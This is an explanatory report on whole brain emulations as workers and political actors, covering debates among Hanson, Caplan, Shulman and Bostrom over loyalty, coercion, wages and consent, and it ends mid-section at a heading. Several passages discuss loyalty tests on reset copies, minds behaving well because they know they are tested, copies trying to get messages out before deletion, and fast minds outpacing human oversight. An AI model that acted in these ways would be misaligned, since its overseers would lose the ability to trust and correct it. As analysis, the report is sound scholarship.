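# Whole Brain Emulations as Independent Economic and Political Actors

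## What a brain emulation is and how the argument began

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, faithful enough that it thinks and acts as that person would. Nobody has built one. Research had got about as far as the fruit fly when Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) surveyed it in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Older texts call such a model an "upload", and the economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em". Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman have argued that emulations would be economic and political actors who work, save, bargain and seek influence for their own ends. Since software is cheap to copy and can run fast, they could overtake biological humans in numbers and wealth.

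### From a brain to a running program

*Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) lists three requirements for an emulation: fast, highly parallel computers; a scan of the brain at fine spatial and chemical resolution; and a model of each type of brain cell that describes how incoming signals become outgoing signals and changes inside the cell. The scan shows which cells the brain contains and how they connect. The builders assign each cell the model for its type, connect the models as the cells are connected in the scanned brain, and run the result.

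A law firm might pay to scan the brain of a lawyer who drafts commercial contracts, then rent space in a data centre to run the resulting program. If the emulation is successful, the program knows her clients, writes the indemnity clause she would have written, and shares her dislike of a particular opposing lawyer.

An early scan would probably destroy the lawyer's brain. Current mapping methods, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe them, work on dead tissue. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image each one. Software then traces the cells, and people correct its mistakes. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, also expects the first scans to be destructive. Because the example is more useful if the lawyer survives, it assumes a later method that spares her.

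Someone could build a working mind without knowing how minds work. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares the job to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without understanding what it does, as long as they understand the language it is written in. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of synapses and cells. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, likewise say that the builders need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part's state changes from moment to moment. The builders don't need to know how those parts together produce an ability such as legal judgement.

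Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation faces two problems. First, it requires some understanding of the brain, if only to know which data to collect and how to test the result. Second, it works only if there is a level below which finer details can be ignored, a condition they call scale separation. Computers meet this condition, since one can reproduce a chip's logic without tracking its electric currents, but turbulent fluids don't. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, emulation is infeasible. Which biological details a faithful model needs is still an open question.

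A faithful emulation can also behave differently from the original. Brains are noisy, and small disturbances can grow, so the emulated lawyer would soon do things that the living one does not. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that her behavior stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish a simulation, which reproduces outward results, from an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of those results. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. By the same test, a chatbot trained on all of the lawyer's emails is not an emulation of her, however well it drafts.

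Emulating a brain also differs from designing an intelligence. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares AI models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping, because the models process information through architectures unlike the brain's. For this report, the main difference is where the aims come from. Developers try to give an AI system its aims, whereas an emulation starts with the aims, memories and grievances of an adult, which no engineer chose. Hanson told the 2012 audience that an emulation asked to do a job might do it, given enough reason. How much reason it would need is disputed. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), expects people to copy the most robot-like workers and treat them as slaves.

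### What software makes possible for a person

The most important feature of an emulation is that it can be copied. When a technician reads out the state of the emulated lawyer and writes it into blank hardware, there are two of her, with the same memories up to that moment and different ones afterwards. Both have her legal training. In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson guessed that the first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

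A saved state that nobody runs is a backup. Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* that emulations could afford to save one at least every five minutes of their own time, so the lawyer would lose only a few minutes of memory if the data centre burned down. The firm can also use a saved state to pause her on Friday and restart her in March, without her experiencing the time between. Because a state is data, she can travel over a communication line to a computer in another country.

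An emulation's speed-up is how many times faster than a biological human it runs. Its subjective time, meaning time as the emulation experiences it, is calendar time multiplied by the speed-up. At a speed-up of 1,000, the lawyer finishes an eight-hour working day in about 29 seconds. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. If he is right, a lawyer at that speed-up costs 1,000 times as much per calendar hour but no more per contract, and the client has the draft before the call ends. Running slowly is correspondingly cheap, and Hanson suggests it as a form of retirement in which the outside world seems to race by.

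Finally, whoever controls the hardware can delete her and give the space to someone else. If she has a recent backup, it is unclear whether this counts as death. Hanson imagines emulations who split off a copy for one short task, end it when the task is done, and think of this as experience they chose not to remember. Many people would call it dying. The view emulations took would greatly affect what work they accepted.

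### Three parties behind one emulation

The emulated lawyer's "creator" could mean any of three parties, and much imprecise discussion of emulations serving their creators comes from confusing the three.

The original is the biological person whose brain was scanned. The funder is whoever pays for the scan, or for a further copy, and expects a return, here the law firm. The operator is whoever controls the hardware the emulation runs on, here the data centre. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) use "creators" for both an AI's first developer and anyone who causes a particular instance to exist. They say both have a duty to consider its welfare. Because so many parties can share this duty, it doesn't settle whose instructions the emulation has reason to follow.

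The original may hope for a loyal double who looks after her family, while the firm wants billable work. Hanson's 1994 essay also has a contract lawyer, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original keeps the job, the spouse and the painting, and the copy starts from scratch, perhaps with a loan to repay for its own brain and body. So the two may agree about nearly everything and still be in quite different positions from the start.

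The funder's claim could take several legal forms. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson suggests that cheap emulated workers could be undocumented illegals, legal slaves of their creators or owners, free minds who rent their hardware and face "eviction" if they don't pay, or free minds in debt who face "repossession". The firm might therefore own the lawyer or only be her largest creditor.

The data centre may have no claim on her beyond the rent, but it has physical control, and a dishonest operator could copy her, alter her or hold her in secret. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole a single copy of an emulation, they might make millions of illicit copies and torture them into slave labour. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can be equivalent to kidnapping.

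One party can fill two roles. A rich lawyer could pay for her own scan, a large firm could own the servers, and an emulation that had saved enough could fund its own copies. An emulation might serve one of the three faithfully but be useless or hostile to the others.

### What Hanson's scenario assumes

Hanson's method in *The Age of Em* is to assume cheap emulations and then apply standard economics and other settled science to the world that would contain them. The scenario rests on these assumptions:

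1. Emulations behave faithfully. The emulated lawyer can do the lawyer's job, and she keeps the lawyer's habits and personality.
2. Nobody can usefully redesign the mind. Users have to treat it as an opaque box, apart from a limited set of tweaks. They can't merge two copies that have diverged, or extract the legal skill and leave the rest.
3. Hardware is cheap enough that running an emulation costs less than the work is worth.
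4. Human-type labour is still in demand. Hanson assumed that when emulations arrived, other artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human-level ability.
5. Regulation is weak and markets are competitive, so that people who want to make copies can.

Ruling out redesign keeps emulations recognisably human, which lets Hanson use evidence about humans to reason about them. It also seems to be the assumption most likely to undermine itself. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that an emulated brain would be an ideal test bed for neuroscience. A world with many emulations should therefore learn to alter minds sooner than a world without them. Hanson accepts that the era would end in roughly this way. In the 1994 essay, he argues that it could still be long for those inside it, because minds running at high speed would live through a great deal of history in a few calendar years.

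Hanson assumes weak regulation as a reference point because economists can predict competitive markets better than they can predict anything else. He told the 2012 audience that this did not mean there should be no regulation. The assumption that has aged worst is the demand for human-type labour, which Hanson had already made conditional in 1994, when he headed his opening argument "If A.I. Is Hard".

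Hanson was never very confident in his assumptions or the analysis built on them. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes his estimate that the analysis would usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10% whether or not they held. Taken literally, these figures imply about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold, if the analysis is useless when they fail.

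### Where consciousness comes in

The list deliberately omits consciousness because the economic argument requires only that an emulation can fill a social role, such as a job. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish this from having experiences like the original's and from counting as the same person continuing to live. A client can use a sound contract whether or not the emulation that drafted it was conscious. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, says that emulations could replace humans in almost any cognitive task whether or not they have mental states, and Hanson remarked in 2012 that human doubts about emulations' consciousness hardly affect the analysis.

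Whether the firm wrongs the lawyer by deleting her depends on whether she is conscious, and people's sympathy for her will depend on whether they believe she is. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious. Caplan, as quoted by a reader at Econlib, thinks ems "wouldn't really be conscious anyway". Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* says the biggest risk is that unconscious uploads might replace people who feel.

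The economics of emulations also can't be fully separated from the question of consciousness. Hanson wrote in 1994 that an emulation must act as if it feels. Many people will therefore believe that it does. Voters who believe it may demand rights for emulations, limits on copying or a ban on deletion, and the assumption of weak regulation may then fail. The original person's beliefs matter too, because a lawyer who regards the scan as survival will volunteer on very different terms from one who regards it as a stranger getting her memories.

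### The main works

*If Uploads Come First* appeared in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994 and already contained most of the argument: loans to pay for copies, a population explosion, falling wages, rising total wealth, and advice to integrate emulations into society instead of banning them. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) added a warning, as Shulman summarises it, that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely eliminate happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future.

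The technical work came next, with Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which grew out of a May 2007 Oxford workshop that deliberately left economics and ethics aside. Shulman took up the social question in a January 2010 Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, and in the paper on superorganisms. Superorganisms are Shulman's term for groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's aims. Shulman asked what copies could do as a bloc, whereas Hanson had treated them mainly as workers in a market.

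Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) presented emulation, alongside hand-designed algorithms, as a route to greater-than-human minds. The online guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* highlights the book's point that how much warning the world gets depends on which of the three ingredients arrives last. Hanson's *The Age of Em*, published in 2016 and enlarged in 2018, explains that if computers come last, people see the change coming and many can take part, whereas if cell models come last, the change arrives without warning and few take part. The rest of the book describes emulations' cities, courts, marriages and swearing.

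Starting in 2020, Shulman and Bostrom widened the subject to digital minds of every kind, emulated or designed. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), a draft that became a book chapter in 2021, argues that such minds could have stronger moral claims to resources than humans have, partly because they could be so numerous and live so cheaply. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, also first drafted in 2020, covers institutions, including voting and the social safety net.

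## Whether emulations would serve the people who make them

An emulation starts with the motives the original had on the day of the scan. An emulated lawyer is fond of the same people, wants the same promotion, resents working on Sundays, and does not want to die. Her firm should expect her to do what the original would have done, whether that is working unpaid out of devotion or asking for a raise and then leaving for a competitor. Paying for the scan gives the firm a claim on her and perhaps control of her hardware, but it does not make her more loyal. She may be less loyal, because she remembers having a salary, a home and the right to resign, all of which the original still has.

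Bostrom remarked in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that humans are rarely willing slaves. In an online discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a commenter called claynaff gave an evolutionary reason to expect the same of emulations. An unaltered emulation has all the evolved traits of a human brain, including strong resistance to working for an employer for free. People help their relatives, give in ways that raise their status, and do favours that they expect others to return, but they rarely make sacrifices that bring them no benefit.

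That is about right for a typical person, but nobody would choose whom to scan at random. Funders could look for the unusual person who likes to serve, and most of the dispute is about how much they could achieve this way.

### Caplan's case for obedience

Bryan Caplan thinks the funder could achieve nearly everything. He and Hanson are colleagues, and they argued the point on their blogs through the summer of 2016. In his first review of *The Age of Em*, at Econlib, Caplan asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, by which he meant humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Hanson took him to mean that all emulations would be slaves with no human personality. Caplan corrected this to a large majority who are effectively slaves and have little human personality, and gave his reasons in five steps:

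1. Most people wouldn't see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either. Empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with each other, and people feel only a mild form of it for other animals.
2. Humans would at first control which brains they copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers, self-interest would guide these choices, and slavery would be an available option.
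3. Those barriers aside, an owner has only one selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves, which is ignorance of what they can do. This holds especially if the owner can pick docile personalities in advance.
4. Copying removes the ignorance. The owner makes a few dozen copies, gives them life-or-death incentives, sees what they accomplish, and threatens every other copy with horrible pain for doing less.
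5. Human control would last. The cost of treating emulations more nicely would rise as their economy grew, and owners would have bred them for docility like farm animals, so there is little reason to fear organised rebellion.

The third and fourth steps rest on a problem with quotas that Caplan had described a month earlier. An owner who threatens to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90% of them. If the owner sets a lower quota, the most capable slaves can work less hard than they could. But if the workers are a thousand copies of one lawyer, the owner knows how much that lawyer can do when terrified, can set the quota at that level, and seldom has to carry out the threat.

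Caplan explains that owners would select emulations for docility because the owner of a docile slave doesn't have to spend anything on scaring her. Historical owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason, and he regards emulation as a quicker way to get the same result. Owners would then use threats against any resistance that remained after selection.

A good deal of Hanson's book depends on whether Caplan is right that emulations would be robot-like. Hanson challenged him to audit five random pages from the book, and Caplan judged 80% of the claims he picked out to be wrong. Hanson recounted in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, and got 63%. Half of those disagreements came from Caplan's robot-like view of emulations, and without them the figure fell to 31%.

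### Whether people would feel for emulations

Caplan begins by predicting that people will treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like videogame characters. He also argues on philosophical grounds that they would be right to do so. He wrote at Econlib that a diary is full of reported thoughts and feelings, but nobody believes that the diary has any. The same goes for films, tape recordings and chess programs. Since so many unconscious things imitate conscious ones, he doesn't think an emulation's eloquence should persuade anybody that it is conscious. Several of his readers replied that none of the things he lists can hold a conversation.

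Hanson answered with a 2007 study in *Science* in which 2,400 people compared 13 characters, among them a baby, a dog, a robot, a dead woman and God, on 18 mental capacities. One factor, which the researchers called "experience" and which covered capacities such as pain, fear, joy and personality, explained 88% of the variation. It correlated at 0.85 with the wish to avoid harming the character. A second factor, "agency", covered planning, memory and self-control, and explained another 8%. Hanson concluded that people judge how human something is in a simple way that leaves little room for a separate factor such as what it is made of. He argued that the robot scored low because people thought it felt little, and that an emulation would be more articulate than most humans and could soon change their minds. He offered to bet $10,000 that a larger survey with convincing robot characters would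 show this.

Caplan turned the bet down. He gives little weight to any single paper, and he doubted that survey answers would predict how people behave. He seems to be right on the second point. The study measured whether people wished to avoid harming a character, but not what they would give up to avoid it. Factory farming, which Bostrom and Shulman name as the kind of outcome to avoid with digital minds, continues even though most people would say that pigs feel pain. Sympathy for emulations would probably be stronger than Caplan expects, but it might still be too weak to stop a harmful practice if the practice were profitable enough.

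### Testing for loyalty, and resetting

Shulman's 2010 paper describes ways for an operator to test an emulation's loyalty rather than guess at its personality. Every copy made from a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties, so the operator can put some copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and can observe their software directly while they run. For example, one copy of an emulated lawyer might find a client's account unlocked, while another gets a call from a rival firm. Because each test starts from the same saved state, no copy remembers the earlier tests, and the operator can keep trying new temptations. If the copies behave well, the operator can put fresh ones to work.

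Copies of a tested emulation would gradually change as they had experiences of their own, and their loyalties might change too. Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a limited time, before its values drift, and starting another from the tested state.

No employer has ever had anything like this, but it has a weak point. In Shulman's scheme the copies consent to their deletion, and he says that self-concerned individuals would prefer to escape. An operator could of course delete them without asking. But a copy who knows that she has until Thursday, and minds, will have good reason to spend Wednesday trying to get a message out. The operator has to find a state that is loyal and also content to be replaced, which few people would be. (A later section looks at why some might.)

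The tests could also mislead. The lawyer doesn't remember any particular test, but she may well know that her firm runs them and behave impeccably in every situation for that reason. It would help if somebody could read her motives directly from the running brain model. Hanson's assumption that nobody can usefully redesign an emulation suggests that this would be hard. But that assumption rests on human-level intelligence being difficult to understand, and the blogger Peter McCluskey, in a review of Hanson's book, lists this among the points he is most uncertain about. If nobody could read an emulation's motives, the operator would have to judge it by its behaviour.

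In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objected mainly to the drawbacks. Biological and cultural evolution have long shaped humans into loyal team members, and he suspects that pushing this further would reduce other qualities, such as mental agility. Resetting also erases what workers have learned. Workers in many jobs improve as they learn about their customers, tools and suppliers, but a lawyer whom the firm resets every Monday would lose whatever she had learned about a client that week. The firm could save and test her newer state instead, but it would have to do this again for each specialised copy, because nobody can merge what two copies have learned.

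Resetting is therefore best suited to short tasks that don't require memory of earlier ones. Hanson also doubts that funders need devoted emulations at all. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its running costs. More people would accept such terms than would devote themselves entirely to an organisation.

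### Who would volunteer

Hanson replies to Caplan's second step that the first scans would destroy the brain. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he argues that either the first people scanned regard emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody is killing them against their will. In *The Future of Slavery*, also from 2016, he adds that the first volunteers would be high earners at the peak of their careers, living in a world that forbids slavery. A successful lawyer, for example, would have a lot to lose and could insist on a good contract.

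This argument works well against the idea that emulations would begin as slaves, but less well for later emulations. Hanson expects destructive scans of the most promising young children to follow soon after the first scans, and a child can't volunteer or bargain as the lawyer can. Once scanning no longer kills, people with little concern for their copies could agree to almost anything. In *Superintelligence 18*, part of the same online reading group, one participant thought it would be easy to find such people, since an egoist who doesn't identify with a copy has no selfish reason to care what happens to it. Such an egoist would refuse a destructive scan because they would see it as death. After a harmless scan, the copy would be an egoist too, so the funder would get a cheap contract with a worker who resents terms it remembers accepting for someone else.

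The most important limit, which Hanson concedes, is that if the law came to allow slavery and an owner enslaved even one productive emulation, copies of it could fill a whole slave sector. The outcome would then depend on whether slavery is an efficient way to get work done, and hardly at all on whether anyone else was willing.

### Whether coercion would pay

Hanson and Caplan agree that competition would favour the most productive combination of person, training and working conditions, but disagree about what that combination would be.

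In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, Hanson asks how the boss of a galley gets the crew to row. If the boss can watch each rower, whipping the slack ones works. If the boss can see only the ship's speed, he must punish everybody or nobody. If he knows only the ship's arrival time, weather and luck matter so much that rowing harder barely changes a rower's chance of a whipping. Harsher penalties strengthen the incentive, but noisier measurement weakens it, and with enough noise even the worst penalty fails.

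Workers also know things the boss doesn't. They can always use some of this knowledge to make their own lives easier, a gain economists call an information rent. Caplan's test copies would reduce one kind of rent, because the owner would know how able the worker is in general. But Hanson says that in modern jobs most such rents come from knowledge of the particular situation. Test copies would show the firm how well the lawyer drafts, but not whether Tuesday's indemnity clause was the best she could have got, given what the other side said on the phone. If she is angry, she can also harm the firm in many ways that nobody would notice.

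An owner could use copying against this problem too, by giving the same case to ten copies and comparing the results. This would cost ten times as much, but the owner would only need to do it now and then. It would catch a copy who had slacked off for her own reasons, but not a resentment that all ten shared, because they would probably hold back in similar ways.

Hanson's evidence that coercion does harm comes from management research. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he says that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour, and that employers who want creativity, careful thought or initiative mostly use other means. Caplan answers that this research covers workers who are free to quit. An employer who hurts free workers loses them, so the rarity of pain in today's offices is weak evidence of how well it would work on someone who can't leave. His example is the Soviet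 nuclear programme, whose scientists worked in fear of execution and quickly produced a bomb. When Hanson pointed to the low output of Soviet and Nazi slaves, Caplan replied that the main purpose of the camps was to crush enemies and that output was secondary.

Caplan is right about the limits of the research, but his example is weaker than he thinks. The physicists who feared Stalin may also have wanted the bomb, or the prestige of building it, and we can't separate these motives using a single case. The evidence fits the view that terror can get hard work out of experts when the goal is clear and success is obvious, as with a bomb. Much of a commercial lawyer's work is harder to judge.

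### Whether docility would pay

If coercion spoils complex work, an owner might do better with a docile worker who doesn't need to be coerced. Hanson looked for data on docile workers and found none on slaves. In the standard five-factor model of personality, docility belongs to a trait called passivity, which is associated mostly with neuroticism, somewhat with agreeableness, and with low openness. Neurotic people are less productive, the effect of openness depends on the job, and only agreeableness seems to help in most jobs.

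Caplan might say that with billions of people to choose from, the makers of emulations will find a brilliant lawyer who is also meek. Hanson replies that some markets already select workers this way. A few actors, musicians, athletes and writers supply the whole world, and their employers can pick from everyone alive, yet the people at the top of those fields are not known for being docile.

Comparisons with free workers such as film stars probably understate how much an owner would value docility. A film star can quit, so she keeps most of what her talent earns. A studio that owned her would get far more out of her if she were meek, and would accept somewhat less talent in exchange. The comparison still counts against Caplan's more extreme picture, in which emulations never disagree with one another and have hardly any personality. Hanson argues in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would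 matter more than everything else only if rebellion were frequent and costly. In that case, either the rebellions or the extreme docility needed to prevent them would put slaves at a big disadvantage to free workers.

Owners could also try to make emulations docile. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, expected companies to drug and alter emulations until they thought only about their assigned task. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that people who take breaks get more done, apparently regardless of motivation, and that people whose minds wander find problems they weren't assigned to look for. He added that single-minded workers often lose out to colleagues who attend to relationships and office politics. He limited the claim to the early period, since an owner with centuries of subjective time to experiment might find alterations with fewer of these drawbacks.

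Slavery may also bring an owner little profit. If competition pushes pay close to the cost of hardware and energy, as the next section explains, a slave earns little more than she costs to run. A reader of Overcoming Bias considered a surplus of 0.1%, which monitoring costs of 0.1% would use up entirely. Another reader pointed out that whoever owns the computers could rent them to a free and very driven emulation and take nearly everything she earned as rent, because her alternative is not to run. In his review, McCluskey asked whether the wages Hanson predicts would be 1% or 50% above subsistence, and thought Hanson hinted at the latter. A 50% surplus would make slavery worth some trouble to an owner.

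All of this assumes that owners want profit. The finding that kindness is efficient does not protect an emulation whose owner enjoys power. Hanson allows that humans might have a passion for dominating creatures they don't respect, and might force emulations to be extremely docile even if that lowered output. He later read a collection of advice by American slave owners, and says in *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition* that it made him rethink his impression that the main harm of slavery in the American South was the use of pain to get more work out of people in simple jobs.

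### Four ways to divide control and income

So far, "slavery" has referred to several different arrangements. Hanson distinguishes the rights to control a worker's pain, control her actions and receive her income, and describes four ways people have divided these rights.

Under *full control*, the owner holds all of these rights and uses pain or the threat of it to force the worker to do particular things. Hanson's examples are rowing a galley, mining silver, picking cotton and advancing on a simple front line. In the lawyer's case, the firm would tell her what to write and hurt her if she stopped.

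Under *mixed control*, a worker decides many details of her work, seldom suffers pain, and keeps some income or status. Owners often treated domestic slaves this way, as well as slaves whose work required judgement or who could easily escape or do damage. Some eventually bought their freedom. Hanson thinks ordinary employment gives employers similar rights for short periods, and that the main difference is how easily workers can change jobs.

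Under *debt*, she owes the firm money, perhaps for her scan and hardware, but chooses her own job and living arrangements. The creditor may instead take a percentage of her income, or a fixed payment plus a percentage, as owners of slaves in southern American cities commonly did. (Emulations might also borrow to pay for further copies, which belongs with the discussion of wages.)

Under *ransom*, an emulation and her associates buy the rights back. She often ends up owing the price to someone who can motivate and monitor her better than the old owner could.

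Hanson expects mostly mixed control and debt, because most jobs would be complex. He doesn't rule out slavery, and says full control would probably be efficient in some niches of a large economy. But he thinks adding slavery to a debt would gain the creditor little and hurt motivation. Poor people in the past sometimes sold themselves or their children to eat, but a poor emulation could run more slowly and stay free. Stronger states and better credit markets would also make slavery less likely. He lists easier monitoring and the difficulty of escape as factors that would favor it.

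The history behind this forecast needs some correction. Hanson wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and gave about 10% for both the Roman Empire and the American South. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, replied that the share in the South ran from at least 25% in Tennessee to as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hanson then said the 10% was for the whole United States. A national average understates how common slavery was where the law allowed it and the work suited it. If the law allowed slavery for emulations, and some jobs suited full control, this record gives no reason to expect the share of slaves in those jobs to stay near 10%.

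Hanson had suggested that failures in credit markets might explain why southern owners didn't turn slaves into debtors, though he thought it more plausible that full control was especially productive on plantations. Bradley Hansen also questioned the credit explanation, citing historians who have documented well-developed credit markets that helped people buy slaves. Hanson answered that well-developed markets can still fail. Even so, cheap credit seems to help whoever has the legal right to borrow. The emulated lawyer could use it to buy herself out if she could sign a contract, but otherwise it would help the firm buy more copies of her.

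### Checking on a fast worker

Hanson counts easier monitoring as a point in favour of slavery, but monitoring is easy only if the monitor can keep up with the workers. In a comment on Caplan's five steps, McCluskey asked what happens if a human owner checks on the workers once a day.

For an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human, one calendar day is 1,000 subjective days, or 2.7 years, though McCluskey said 3 or 4. He compared these workers to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, a setting where slavery is not known to have worked well. If nobody checks on the lawyer from six on Friday evening to nine on Monday morning, she has more than seven years to herself. To see her once per subjective day, the owner would have to check every 86 seconds. McCluskey expected top managers to do something like millennia of work between checks, which implies a speed-up of several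 hundred thousand.

The owner could pause her. Suppose that after each eight-hour working day, which takes 29 seconds, the firm stops her while a human spends ten minutes reviewing her work. That is a normal amount of supervision, equivalent to one full-time supervisor for every 48 workers. But she would then finish a working day only every ten and a half minutes, which reduces her speed-up from 1,000 to about 46. The delay hardly matters for a contract that the client will read tomorrow, but it matters a great deal when each step waits on the one before, as in running a company whose rivals are also emulations. McCluskey thought a company under substantial human control would be too static to compete with one whose managers had more discretion. He also couldn't see what would stop emulations from founding their own companies and getting rich before humans could react.

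Emulations could serve as overseers, since they can run as fast as the workers, but then somebody has to watch the overseers. Hanson makes the same point about the galley, where the lowest bosses can see the rowers best but are hard to give good incentives if the higher bosses can't see well themselves. McCluskey also expects emulated managers to sympathise with emulated workers, for the same reasons that human managers sympathise with human workers. An emulation who believed that emulations have no experiences that matter would be hard to motivate, because it would have little reason to care about its own future.

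Shulman's tools make the problem much smaller. Humans could spend months testing one saved overseer, use thousands of copies of it, and replace each copy after a short shift. Bostrom and Shulman describe an inspector with full access to a private computer, who reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards all memory of the visit. Humans would have to trust one well-studied saved state, which is far easier than trusting thousands of individuals who have each lived for years since they were last examined.

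Emulated overseers should work well for enforcing rules that are easy to state, such as a ban on copying client files or contacting an outside server. They are less suited to judging the quality of work. An overseer who starts fresh every morning doesn't know the client or the history of the case, but one who stays long enough to learn them may also befriend the workers. Any flaw that the tests missed in the tested state would also be present in every overseer. Emulated overseers could therefore prevent much theft and escape, but the quality of complex work would still depend on the workers' goodwill.

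### Why consent is a weak safeguard

A funder might avoid these problems by using only emulations who agree to serve. Bostrom and Shulman think that a mind capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. But they also say that consent doesn't reliably protect a mind's interests, even when the mind is as capable as a human adult, and they worry most about two situations.

In the first, an unusually compliant individual makes many copies of itself. Consent protects workers today partly because most people refuse bad offers. If only one lawyer in 100,000 would accept a contract with no pay and no holidays, a firm offering it can fill almost none of its posts. With emulations, the firm needs to find her only once. Her copies can fill every post, so the other 99,999 refusals no longer give the firm a reason to improve the offer. If there is enough demand for compliance,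 the result is an enormous exploited underclass whose members have all agreed to their working conditions.

In the second case, someone engineers the consent. Shulman suggested that experimenters could try different ways of teaching on thousands or millions of copies and keep the ones that performed best. An operator could search for agreement in the same way, by making an offer to copies of the lawyer after a good night's sleep, after a bereavement, and in 500 different wordings, then keeping the copy who said yes. She would have understood the offer and answered freely, but the operator would have chosen which of her answers to count.

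For this reason, Bostrom and Shulman don't accept approval as enough, even when it is sincere and given afterwards. They think people should try not to make a mind that will probably lead a wretched life, even if it would be glad to exist. They don't object in general to giving a mind particular motives, and a person who enjoys her work may have a good life, whoever chose her for it. A reasonable safeguard would have to cover how the emulation's life goes as well as what she signed.

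In the reading group, Hanson insisted that a low wage is not like slavery, since most people in history were poor but few of them lived as slaves did. A poor emulation could also be free of hunger, cold and sickness. That is a fair point about comfort, but poverty weakens consent. Another participant expected people facing starvation to accept extensive experiments on their minds in return for little more than a promise not to be left in abject pain.

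### Servants, employees or independent actors

The emulated lawyer could end up in quite different positions with the same personality, depending mostly on whether she can leave and what she can take with her.

An emulation would be a servant if the law let someone own it and no rival operator could legally run it. Short, easily checked tasks would help the owner, who could then reset the emulation without losing much and use threats fairly effectively. Emulating a person who was both skilled and content to obey would help more, but an owner with secure control of the hardware could manage without such a person. Under these conditions, Caplan's claim that humans would own everything and emulations nothing could be true, even if he is wrong about emulations' personalities.

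An emulation would be an employee if she could quit and have another operator run her, but earned little more than the cost of her hardware. The firm would have to treat her well enough to keep her knowledge of its clients and avoid sabotage, but it wouldn't have to make her rich. She could owe a debt and still be an employee, as long as she could choose whom to work for while she repaid it. If the only operator willing to run her was also her creditor, she would be close to a servant, regardless of her title in the contract.

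To be an independent actor, an emulation would need to own property and keep some of what she earned. Savings would let her rent her own hardware, pay for her own copies, and turn down work. Running much faster than a human would also help, because she could found a business and run it for subjective years before a human regulator had reviewed her application. She would pursue the interests she inherited, and her funder would have little or no influence over her.

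Different emulations could hold different positions among these at the same time, and some could move between them. Caplan thinks the humans of the time should hope for servants. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on the blog Bet On It, he expects that robot-like minds would leave humans in charge and that human-like ones would probably do terrible things to them, a danger that a later section examines. But funders can't easily have both the obedience he hopes for and the speed and judgement that would make emulations so valuable. A firm that wants the lawyer's best work at 1,000 times human speed will have to leave her alone for what she experiences as years at a time.

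## How copying sets wages

The emulated lawyer's wage depends mostly on the cost of running another lawyer as good as her. Human contract lawyers earn well partly because each one takes about 25 years to raise and train, whereas copying an emulated lawyer requires only blank hardware. Hanson used her case in the 1994 essay to work out how copying affects wages, and much of his later writing about poor emulations builds on that analysis.

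### The contract lawyer's decision

The lawyer in Hanson's example doesn't care whether there are more people like her. When someone offers to pay for a copy, which would have to start from scratch, she considers whether the copy would find its life worth living on what it could earn. She agrees if its wages, plus interest on any savings she gives it, would cover the lowest standard of living she could be content with.

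If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings, so nobody has to give it any money. In an invented example, a computer that runs the lawyer at human speed costs $4,000, and a five-year loan at 8% costs about $1,000 a year to repay. Electricity and cooling cost another $1,000 a year, in line with Hanson's later estimate that emulations would spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware. If clients pay $150,000 a year for a contract lawyer, the copy could repay the whole loan in two weeks.

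Hanson then considers how the worker feels about having copies around. She may enjoy their company, but each copy also competes with her for clients. Suppose that, all things considered, she will make copies if the expected income is above $20,000. At a wage of $150,000 she accepts the offer, and her copies accept similar offers because they think as she does. They keep copying until the wage falls to $20,000.

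The wage falls because clients buy the most valuable legal work first, so a hundredth lawyer checks contracts that were hardly worth checking before. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes the same mechanism for AI that can do human work: if workers multiply faster than the other resources they need, each additional worker adds less output, and wages fall.

### Why a few willing lawyers are enough

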